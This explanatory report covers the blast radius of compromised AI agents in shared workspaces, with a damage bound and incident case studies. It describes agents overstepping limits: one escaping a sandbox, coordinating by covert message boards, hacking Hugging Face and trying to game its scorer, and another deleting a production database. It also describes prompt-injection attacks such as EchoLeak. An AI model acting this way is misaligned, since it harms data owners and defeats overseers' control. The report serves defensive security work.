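# The blast radius of a compromised AI agent in a shared workspace: how to estimate it and contain it

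## What is the blast radius of an AI agent?

The blast radius of an AI agent is the harm it could cause if it stopped serving the task people gave it. The term comes from explosives, and engineers use it for any failure that spreads beyond the part that failed. The harm might be a leaked customer list, a few hundred spoiled documents, or an email a client should never have received.

Companies now let agents work in the same places as their staff. Clinton (2026), deputy head of information security at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Zero risk isn't the job* that by July 2026 more than half of the code put forward for review there came from an internal agent. Colleagues summon this kind of agent by tagging it in Slack, a workplace chat service. Official advice is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026),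 co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and isolating them to limit the blast radius when one fails.

### Agents, connectors and tokens

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as file editing, email or database queries. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. NIST asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. This ability matters for damage because an agent may already have acted on a wrong answer, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer still needs a person to act on it.

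A shared workspace is the set of files, messages, code and records that several people and agents read and change. Agents access it through connectors, which are links that let an agent act in another service. A connector usually uses an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use the service within stated limits and without a password.

An agent's blast radius depends partly on whose token it carries. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent that someone runs inside ChatGPT can use that person's connection, so it reaches roughly what the person reaches. In Slack, the agent generally uses a shared connection or one that its builder configured, because Slack cannot pause the run while each user signs in. A junior employee in the channel may then be able to use the agent to get a file they could not open themselves. Security specialists call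 this the "confused deputy" problem.

### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve its task. Injected instructions, stolen credentials or the agent's own error can cause this.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a supplier's document, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because language models receive the user's request and the supplier's document in the same form, and nothing reliably marks one as a command and the other as content. Newer models resist these attacks better, and Clinton reports that success rates keep falling, though not to zero.

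An attacker who copies an agent's key or token can use the service directly. The model may not be involved, in which case its training to refuse harmful requests offers no protection. The Australian Signals Directorate blames such thefts on keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or guard poorly. The attacker's actions then appear in the logs under the name of a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

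An AI agent can cause damage through its own error, without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives an office example. An agent that processes invoices detects that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and pays to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

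NIST files this last kind of behaviour under "uncompromised models", since no one has tampered with them. The wider sense of "compromised" is more useful for estimating damage, because an agent has the same permissions whether it makes a mistake or an attacker steers it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, trace many different attacks to the same mismatch: systems typically check an agent's permissions once, when it signs in, and then leave them fixed, while the agent's reliability goes up and down with whatever it has just read.

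The cause does matter for stopping the damage. Shutting down the agent stops further damage from an error or an injection, provided no work is still running elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a thief who has a working copy of the agent's token.

### Reachable surface, effective blast radius, maximum completed effect

OpenAI distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. The *reachable surface* is everything the agent can read, change or send to, ignoring any controls. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result the agent can cause by itself before a person or another independent check must decide whether it may continue.

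The guide's main example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If the company requires a person to approve each message, that limits what the agent can send. But the agent has still read the records, and their contents might leave by other permitted routes that the approval step does not cover. For example, if the agent can also comment on a document that a customer has open, it can disclose the text there without an approver seeing it. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it can send.

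Controls work better when they sit close to the effect they are meant to prevent. In another of OpenAI's examples, a code repository contains injected instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may try, but if the repository's rules let it propose changes and not merge them, the result is a bad proposal that never reaches the live product. A written instruction to behave well would be a much weaker defence, because the agent might follow the injected instructions instead.

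The most an agent can complete therefore depends heavily on its settings. OpenAI's workspace agents need human approval by default for any action that changes something, but the person who builds the agent can change that default. Two agents with the same connectors may differ greatly in what they can complete unattended.

Even listing what an agent can reach is harder than it looks. Anthropic built an agent to help with incidents in its live systems and gave it a Slack account, read-only access to logs, and the ability to draft documents. In November 2025 the company replaced the underlying model with a newer one and changed nothing else. During an incident, before the responsible engineer had arrived, the agent found the cause in the logs and asked a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and no harm resulted. According to Clinton,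 the first agent had no access to code, but it could message an agent that had it. Calculations of reach therefore have to follow permissions through a graph of accounts and agents.

### Which harms can people reverse?

Clinton's quick formula for blast radius is scope times severity. Severity depends largely on whether anyone can undo the changes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever does the repair must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

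Disclosure fails the last condition as soon as an outsider reads the material, and a backup doesn't help because nothing is missing. Read access is therefore more dangerous than it appears in most permission settings, where "read-only" sounds like the safe choice.

Alteration is the most repairable harm, at least where the service keeps old versions. *Parallax (2026)*, a proposed design for agent systems, takes a snapshot before every overwrite, deletion or database change so that it can be reversed. Reversing a change is harder once a colleague has edited the same file. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work every time. A merge that compared the versions kept that work when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits fell on the same line,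 the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Restoring a file also doesn't undo what people have already done with the altered version, such as sending a customer a quotation based on the wrong price list.

Deleted files can be recovered for a limited time. Microsoft keeps items deleted from SharePoint, its document service, for 93 days, according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*. Google Drive keeps deleted files in the trash for 30 days, and administrators then have 25 more days to restore them before Google purges them, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. An agent with enough permission can empty the Drive trash, leaving only the 25 days for recovery. During that period, an administrator can only restore everything deleted within a range of dates, not individual files.

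Messages sent in someone's name fall between reversible and irreversible actions, and researchers classify them differently. *Task-State Governance (2026)* treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation can compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Whether a correction helps depends largely on the content. A second email can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list to a competitor. An offer or an insult sent under a manager's name may have consequences before the correction arrives.

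The remaining type of harm spreads to other agents. A compromised agent leaves a false record or a hidden instruction in a shared file, and other agents read it and act on it. To reverse this, someone has to find the false record or instruction and every decision based on it. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that most systems record too little to make this possible, and that even fewer undo effects outside the agent's own system.

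Of the 536 agent tools that Waghmare and Sufi classified, they labelled 115, about a fifth, as irreversible and 333 as having no effect on outside systems. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with only about half, and nearly all his changes rated the tools as less reversible.

### An illustrative firm and a simple bound

A hypothetical firm has 200 staff and a sales agent that can read 20,000 files, edit 2,000 of them at 60 edits a minute, and send email to outside addresses. The editing speed is realistic, since Google's *Usage limits* for its Docs service allow a program 60 write requests a minute for each user.

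In OpenAI's terms, the 20,000 files, the 2,000 editable ones and every outside email address are all part of the agent's reachable surface. Requiring approval for outside email shrinks the effective blast radius, but the agent can still alter all 2,000 editable files without anyone making another decision. If the firm drops that requirement, the maximum completed effect probably becomes disclosure of the most sensitive material in the 20,000 files.

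A simple bound shows how much time matters. Let E be the number of items within reach, r the rate at which the agent acts, and T the containment time, which runs from the first harmful action until no further harmful action can take effect. Then

items harmed ≤ min(E, r × T)

If each action harms at most one item, an agent that performs r actions a minute for T minutes can harm at most r × T items or the number of items it can reach, whichever is smaller. This simplified limit counts items without weighing them, so it covers scope in Clinton's sense but not severity.

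For the sales agent, the two terms are equal at E ÷ r, or 2,000 ÷ 60, which is a little over 33 minutes. If the firm contains the agent within 10 minutes, the agent can damage at most 600 files, and cutting the editable files from 2,000 to 1,000 would not change that bound. If containment takes an hour, the agent has time to reach all 2,000 files, and the same cut halves the possible damage. Faster response and lower rates help when containment takes less than about 33 minutes, and narrower permissions help when it takes longer.

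The rate depends on the kind of action. Google Drive allows each user of a program 325,000 quota units a minute, and a deletion uses 50, so the limit is 6,500 deletions a minute. The table assumes that the sales agent's editing permission also covers deletion, and its reading speed is based on the Docs limit of 300 requests a minute.

| Containment time | Files altered, at most | Files deleted, at most | Files read, at most |
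|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1,800 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

At the maximum rate the Drive quota allows, an agent would finish deleting the files in about 18 seconds, too quickly for a person to stop it. Each Drive download uses 200 quota units, so an agent could copy all 20,000 files in about 12 minutes by downloading them, instead of 67.

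T is easy to underestimate because it includes the time before anybody notices the compromise and any time that access or work continues after someone stops the agent. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and that revoking a credential does not halt work already in progress. If the firm stops its agent after 10 minutes but a thief's copy of the token works for an hour, T is an hour.

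The bound counts all items equally, though one payroll file covering 200 people may matter more than 600 old presentations. It also covers only a single agent. Once a second agent acts on the first one's output, both E and r grow, and containing the first agent no longer ends the incident.

A single action can harm many items, which breaks the assumption behind r × T. Changing the sharing settings of one folder can expose everything inside it, and one email can carry a whole customer database. Request limits do not necessarily prevent this. Google's *Usage limits* for Sheets, its spreadsheet service, count a batch of changes as one request however many it contains, so an agent that packs 500 changes into each of its 60 requests a minute makes 30,000 changes a minute. r therefore has to be measured in items, not requests. Where one action can reach everything, r × T does not limit the damage,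 and the only limit is E.

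## What have real incidents shown about how far the damage goes?

Four incidents between August 2025 and October 2026 are documented well enough to trace how the damage began, how far it went and what stopped it. In the first, an attacker used an AI agent's stolen tokens. In the other three, the agents did the damage without an attacker directing them.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses use to handle sales enquiries. Its customers connected it to Salesforce, a service where many companies keep their customer records, and sometimes to their email. Each connection relied on an OAuth access token. In August 2025 an attacker stole these tokens and used them to query the customers' Salesforce accounts directly. The tokens worked without Drift's language model, so the attacker did not have to mislead it.

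According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the records in each account, then exported details of users, customers, sales and support cases. The attacker requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query, then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Support cases can contain these because people paste them in when something isn't working.

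There were many victims because Salesloft held the tokens of many customers. Google analyst Tyler McLellan explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers then used a program to automate the theft for each organisation in turn. McLellan's colleague Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations were "potentially impacted".

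That figure is not a count of confirmed thefts. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce records were unaffected, though one of its email accounts was exposed. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". But Larsen gave the figure before Google discovered that the attacker also had tokens for other services.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the attacks on Salesforce data stopped. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connector and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. The email tokens may therefore have remained valid for about a week after the first revocation. Within each company,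 they gave access only to the mail accounts connected to Drift.

Companies could replace the tokens but not get the copied data back. The attacker deleted the query jobs to hide the theft, but the logs survived, so customers could still look up which records the attacker had copied.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved only the staging environment, where developers test changes.

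According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent used a broadly scoped token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. This also deleted the volume-level backups. Press reports say the deletion took nine seconds, and one describes it as a single request to Railway.

In this incident, r × T did not limit the damage because nobody could have stopped the agent in time. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports that the agent overrode explicit safety instructions. A token that could not delete production storage would have prevented the loss whatever the agent decided.

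The same token could reach both PocketOS's database and its backups, so the company depended on its host, Railway, for help. The incident disrupted the business of PocketOS's car-rental customers in the meantime. Railway helped to recover the data and then improved its safeguards.

The evidence for this incident is thinner than for the others. Much of the press coverage is based on a social media post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, who blamed the "systemic failures" of the suppliers. The deletion and recovery are fairly clear, but the details of what the agent was told and why it acted come mostly from one side.

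### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access and without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products. In the test, ExploitGym, they had to break into pieces of software, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents could install software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and many of them used the same credential for it.

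OpenAI reconstructed what followed in a technical report. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and replied, and agents came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the store fetch material from the internet for them. On 26 June, they gained administrator rights over the store.

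A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. It ran for another week, until the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable on 4 July.

#### Why the first shutdown failed

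On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over the store. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved its storage. A rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, without the shared credential and with the known route to administrator rights blocked. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet through it again. By that afternoon they had a new message board, this time with messages written as folder names.

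The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the store was still, in effect, the only gap in the sandbox. The agents still needed it to install packages, it could still fetch material from outside, and it had other flaws that nobody had discovered.

Clearing the message board was a side effect of the rebuild. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and the responders to the June alert had also seen this, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether testing could restart.

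Rebuilding a server also left the models unchanged, so any behaviour they had learned in training remained. The agents that set up the second board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that the model's training had rewarded similar behaviour, such as probing the surrounding systems for shortcuts.

#### From one server to several clusters

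On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Users had exposed them in a public dataset, and the agent posted them on the board. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. Early on 11 July they got one of its servers to disclose internal credentials, and that afternoon they ran their first command on a server. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

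By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They had downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They had also copied some private data into public datasets, where outsiders could have read it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Many had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI had never switched on such a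 check.

METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not assess how far the security breach went, so the counts of workers and repositories come from OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports the general picture. It was published before OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, and it reports that an autonomous agent system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

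#### What finally ended it

Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. Activity had already dropped the day before because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. So the attack had lost much of its force before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

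The agents meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud storage service and gained full control of the machine running their container. One group regained administrator rights with key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. This group ran on a different model, so a search limited to the original model would have missed it.

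OpenAI blocked the test altogether on 20 July, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. It reported that the related research models had been shut down by 23 July, but later found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. It found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face had no evidence of tampering with its public models, and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI later identified.

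The incident shows that the permissions people grant an agent are not a firm upper limit on E when the agent is a capable hacker. A list of these agents' permissions would have included little more than a sandbox and a package store, but they reached another company by exploiting flaws that nobody had listed. An ordinary office agent is much less likely to behave this way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

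### WorkOS, October 2026

In October 2026, an outside AI agent copied records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which sells sign-in and user-management software to other companies. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes this to a security researcher's agent that had escaped from its test environment. The researcher was running hacking benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for automated security testing, and had not meant the agent to access WorkOS.

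The agent found the tool because part of it was reachable from the internet by mistake. It got in with a predictable credential that developers had meant only for use on their own machines. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October the agent extracted records in bulk, and the tool had no rate limit to slow it down.

An employee noticed that day that one of the connected systems was unusually busy. WorkOS traced the activity to the tool and removed public access, but the bulk retrieval had already ended. Detection in the five days before the copying started could have prevented most of the damage, but the company had very little time to act once it began.

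The sales tool combined records from several systems, so one weak credential gave access to all of them. The agent obtained business contacts, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. A limited number of the support messages contained the email addresses of customers' own users. When WorkOS published its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its production services. An outside forensics firm later confirmed that the incident affected only sales and support systems.

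The researcher came forward after that notice and told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. This is about the best outcome possible after a disclosure, but it depends on the researcher's word. The forensics firm checked that the researcher's agent was responsible, but that doesn't prove that no copies remain. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) adds that nobody has publicly explained how the agent escaped, and that the number of affected customers is unknown.

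### Were the Copilot attacks real incidents?

None of the four incidents began with prompt injection from an outside attacker. Two well-publicised examples of that threat in office software are EchoLeak and ReLeak, both involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They are called zero-click attacks because the victim doesn't have to open a file or follow a link.

Security researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot called EchoLeak, which they published in June 2025 after reporting the flaw to Microsoft. An attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It then follows the instructions and puts confidential text in a web address, which the browser contacts automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

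ReLeak is better treated as a possible attack route than as an actual loss, at least until a company reports a theft. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it as three similar methods, under a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims. The word "campaign" suggests real attacks, but the headline identifies no victim, and the existence of the methods doesn't show that anyone used them to steal data.

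Demonstrations are still useful for estimating reach because they prove that a given product would have let the data out, but they don't show how often attackers try.

### How far can the counts be trusted?

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data-security company Cyera, made the most ambitious attempt to count incidents. They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, the security press and online discussions among practitioners. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, which people then reviewed by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system had caused harm in a company's production systems without any attacker.

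The largest category was "real-world damage," with 137 cases. Of these, 65 involved deleted data or destroyed code, 30 disrupted services, 23 hidden corruption such as invented records, and 19 lost money. In almost all the deletions, as in the PocketOS incident, a coding agent had access to a command line or a code repository and could run destructive commands without asking anyone. In one case, an agent deleted large parts of a Windows drive after its user had left it unattended for about 40 minutes.

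The numbers are slightly inconsistent. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, a total of 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344. A chart shows 69 deletions and 10 financial losses, while the text gives 65 and 19. The set of cases is also loosely defined. It includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers and a retailer's chatbot whose customer records were publicly accessible, neither of which is much like an agent damaging a shared workspace.

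Cyera also sells the kind of controls that the two researchers recommend. The researchers say these controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but they do not describe a test of this. Their finding that deletion is common among reported failures of coding agents is more reliable, because it depends only on the reports and a few misclassified cases would not change it.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, another vendor. Of those surveyed, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope at their organisation, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation.

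"Outside its intended scope" can cover anything from opening the wrong folder to wiping a database, which probably explains much of the gap between the two percentages. Some of the organisations that reported no such behaviour may also have missed it. About 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days.

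The survey's figures on response times are more relevant to blast radius, though respondents estimated these times rather than measuring them. 32% said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. If the survey is roughly right, most firms would contain the sales agent in the earlier example too late to save any of the files it can edit.

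#### Why there is no rate of incidents per agent

A rate needs the number of incidents divided by the number of agents, or better, by the hours they worked or the actions they took. Public reports supply neither part. If N is the number of agents in use, λ the average number of incidents per agent over the period, and p the chance that an incident is noticed and becomes public, then

reported incidents ≈ N × λ × p

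Only the left-hand side, the 188 public cases, is known. Suppose, for illustration, that companies had one million agents in use. If every incident became public, 188 cases would mean about 2 incidents for every 10,000 agents. If only one incident in a hundred became public, the rate would be about 2 for every 100 agents. With ten million agents and full reporting, it would be about 2 for every 100,000, so the same count is compatible with rates a thousand times apart.

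The same problem affects trends. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to companies adopting autonomous coding tools and giving agents more freedom. That is plausible, although two of the tools they name, Claude Code and Devin, had been on sale for months by then. The rise could also come from more agents making errors at the same rate, or from people becoming more willing to report errors. The survey doesn't help here because its unit is the organisation, so a company with 5,000 agents and one mishap counts the same as a company with five agents that go wrong every week.

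The chance of a report also depends on the kind of harm. A deleted database halts the business within minutes, and an angry founder may post about it the same day. Copying leaves the original data in place, so it is easier to miss. WorkOS discovered the copying of its records because one employee happened to notice a busy system. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic public cases and almost certainly undercounts harms that leave no trace. It contains 65 deletions and 22 exposures of data or secrets, but those counts can't establish that agents delete data three times as often as they leak it.

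Even the recorded cause of an incident can depend on who comes forward. On 2 November, WorkOS attributed its breach to an AI-assisted attack framework. Four days later, after the researcher contacted the company, it reclassified the breach as an accident. If the researcher had kept quiet, incident databases would have listed it as an attack.

### The four incidents compared

Individual cases are better evidence of how far damage can go once it starts, and they show which term of the bound mattered. At PocketOS, the only limit on the damage was E, everything the token could delete. At WorkOS, T was five days, and a rate limit or an earlier alert could have saved most of the records. In the Drift thefts, E was large because one supplier held tokens for hundreds of organisations, so no customer could have calculated the total from its own permissions. At Hugging Face, E grew during the attack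 because each stolen credential gave access to more systems.

| | Salesloft Drift | PocketOS | OpenAI and Hugging Face | WorkOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Way in** | Theft of tokens held by Salesloft | Agent's own error during a staging task | Flaws in a package store, then in Hugging Face's servers | Internal tool exposed to the internet |
| **Credential** | Customers' OAuth tokens | Broadly scoped token for the cloud host | Shared store credential, then exposed and stolen Hugging Face credentials | Predictable credential meant for developers |
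| **Speed** | At least 10 days, automated for each organisation | About 9 seconds | Under 13 hours from one worker to several clusters | Bulk copying on one day, five days after first access |
| **Scope** | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | One company's live database and volume backups | 41 workers and four private repositories at Hugging Face, plus OpenAI's research systems | Sales and support records of an unpublished number of customers |
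| **What ended it** | Revocation of the tokens | Nothing, the deletion was complete | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests on 19–20 July | The copying finished before WorkOS closed public access |
| **What was recovered** | Access secured, copied data not recoverable | Data recovered with the host's help | Credentials replaced and systems rebuilt, copied data not recoverable | Researcher says the copies were deleted |

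## What do ransomware and insider cases tell us about agents?

There have been too few agent incidents to show how long a compromise usually lasts or how much of a company it reaches. Investigators have far more experience with ransomware and insiders, and a compromised agent resembles both. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. An insider is someone who causes harm, intentionally or not, through access the organisation gave them.

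### How a ransomware attack unfolds

Ransomware attacks often begin with an employee's email or account. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Malicious and phishing emails started half of the attacks, stolen credentials 23% and software flaws 18%. Some victims had a warning because their credentials had leaked earlier. For half of these victims, the leak came within the 95 days before the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

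The group that breaks in often hands its access to a second group, which carries out the extortion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median time from first access to hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The figures come from over 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, leaving little to hand over.

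The attackers then spread to other machines. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

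Attackers often next target Active Directory, the Microsoft service many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. An attacker who controls it can usually get into almost everything else. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reviews 661 attacks that the company's responders handled between November 2024 and October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median attacker tried to reach Active Directory after 3.4 hours. Data theft typically came about 79 hours into the attack, and defenders detected the attack less than two hours later.

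Many gangs try to take away the victim's alternatives to paying before they encrypt anything. Kutscher describes groups that delete backups from cloud storage, or encrypt the storage a company's virtual machines run on, which disables them all at once.

Attackers launched the ransomware outside business hours in 88% of the cases Sophos reviewed. If business hours are 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday, 70% of launches would fall outside them even if attackers chose times at random.

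#### How long attackers stay, and how much they reach

The median attacker in Sophos's cases went undetected for three days. Mandiant's median was 14 days, partly because its cases include more spies, who try to stay hidden for months. Monitoring also seems to speed up detection. The median was two days among customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring, and five among organisations that called in its incident-response team.

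In the survey, attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, and defenders stopped 41% before any encryption. The survey didn't measure how much data attackers encrypted, so the 56% can't be used to estimate the share of a workspace that an agent would damage.

Attackers still encrypted data in half the cases where the victim's firewall had identified the attack before the ransomware ran, compared with 71% of cases where the firewall never detected it. An alert limits the damage only if someone acts on it, as OpenAI found when its staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert.

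Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* provides better evidence on potential reach. It draws on more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, and part of the report uses attack graphs, which map how one account's permissions lead to another's. In 16% of the organisations mapped this way, Verizon found that an attacker with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or piece of infrastructure. This finding describes possible attack paths and doesn't show how often attackers used them.

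Most ransomware victims recover. Sophos reports that of those whose data attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups, 48% paid the ransom (some did both), and only 2% got nothing back. It also reports that 55% of victims had fully recovered within a week, but that group includes organisations that stopped the attack before encryption.

### Malicious, careless and impersonated insiders

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. Containing an incident took 67 days on average, down from 81 days in 2024. Careless employees caused 53% of the incidents and malicious insiders 27%. The other 20% involved outsiders with stolen credentials, whom Ponemon counts as insiders because they act through an employee's account.

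There are reasons to be cautious about the 67-day average. The sponsor, DTEX, sells insider-risk software, and DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) credits mature insider-risk programmes with reducing losses. Ponemon Institute also reports that organisations contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days. Ponemon (2020) gave the same percentage six years earlier, when the average was 77 days, so the 13% may have been carried over from an old edition. "Careless" incidents also include lapses such as failing to update a laptop. A company that takes 67 days to fix that has been exposed for 67 days but has not necessarily suffered damage for that long.

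Few insider breaches are meant to do harm. Verizon found that insiders caused 12% of breaches, mostly through mistakes such as sending a document to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for just under 4% of breaches, and in 60% of those the motive was convenience. A typical example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home.

Insider misuse is hard to notice while it is happening because the insider is using access that the company granted. When someone with access to sensitive data resigns or loses their job, Verizon recommends reviewing their recent activity. This check caught numerous breaches in Verizon's dataset, though the insider may already have taken the data by then. Agents don't resign, so a company that uses this check on them would need to run it at other times, such as when the model changes or on a fixed date each month.

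Impostors hired as employees can stay hidden even longer. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs, while local accomplices hosted the company laptops so that the workers appeared to be nearby. Kutscher reports that they went undetected for a median of 122 days. Specialists told Verizon that some had been among their employers' best new recruits. Someone with a valid account and good results can therefore escape suspicion for months, but most of these workers seem to have wanted the salary, so the median isn't an estimate of how long a destructive intruder would last.

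### What does an agent have in common with them?

Like an insider, a compromised agent has valid credentials, and each of its actions may look authorised. The quality of its work is also poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction can still finish the report its user asked for and send a copy elsewhere.

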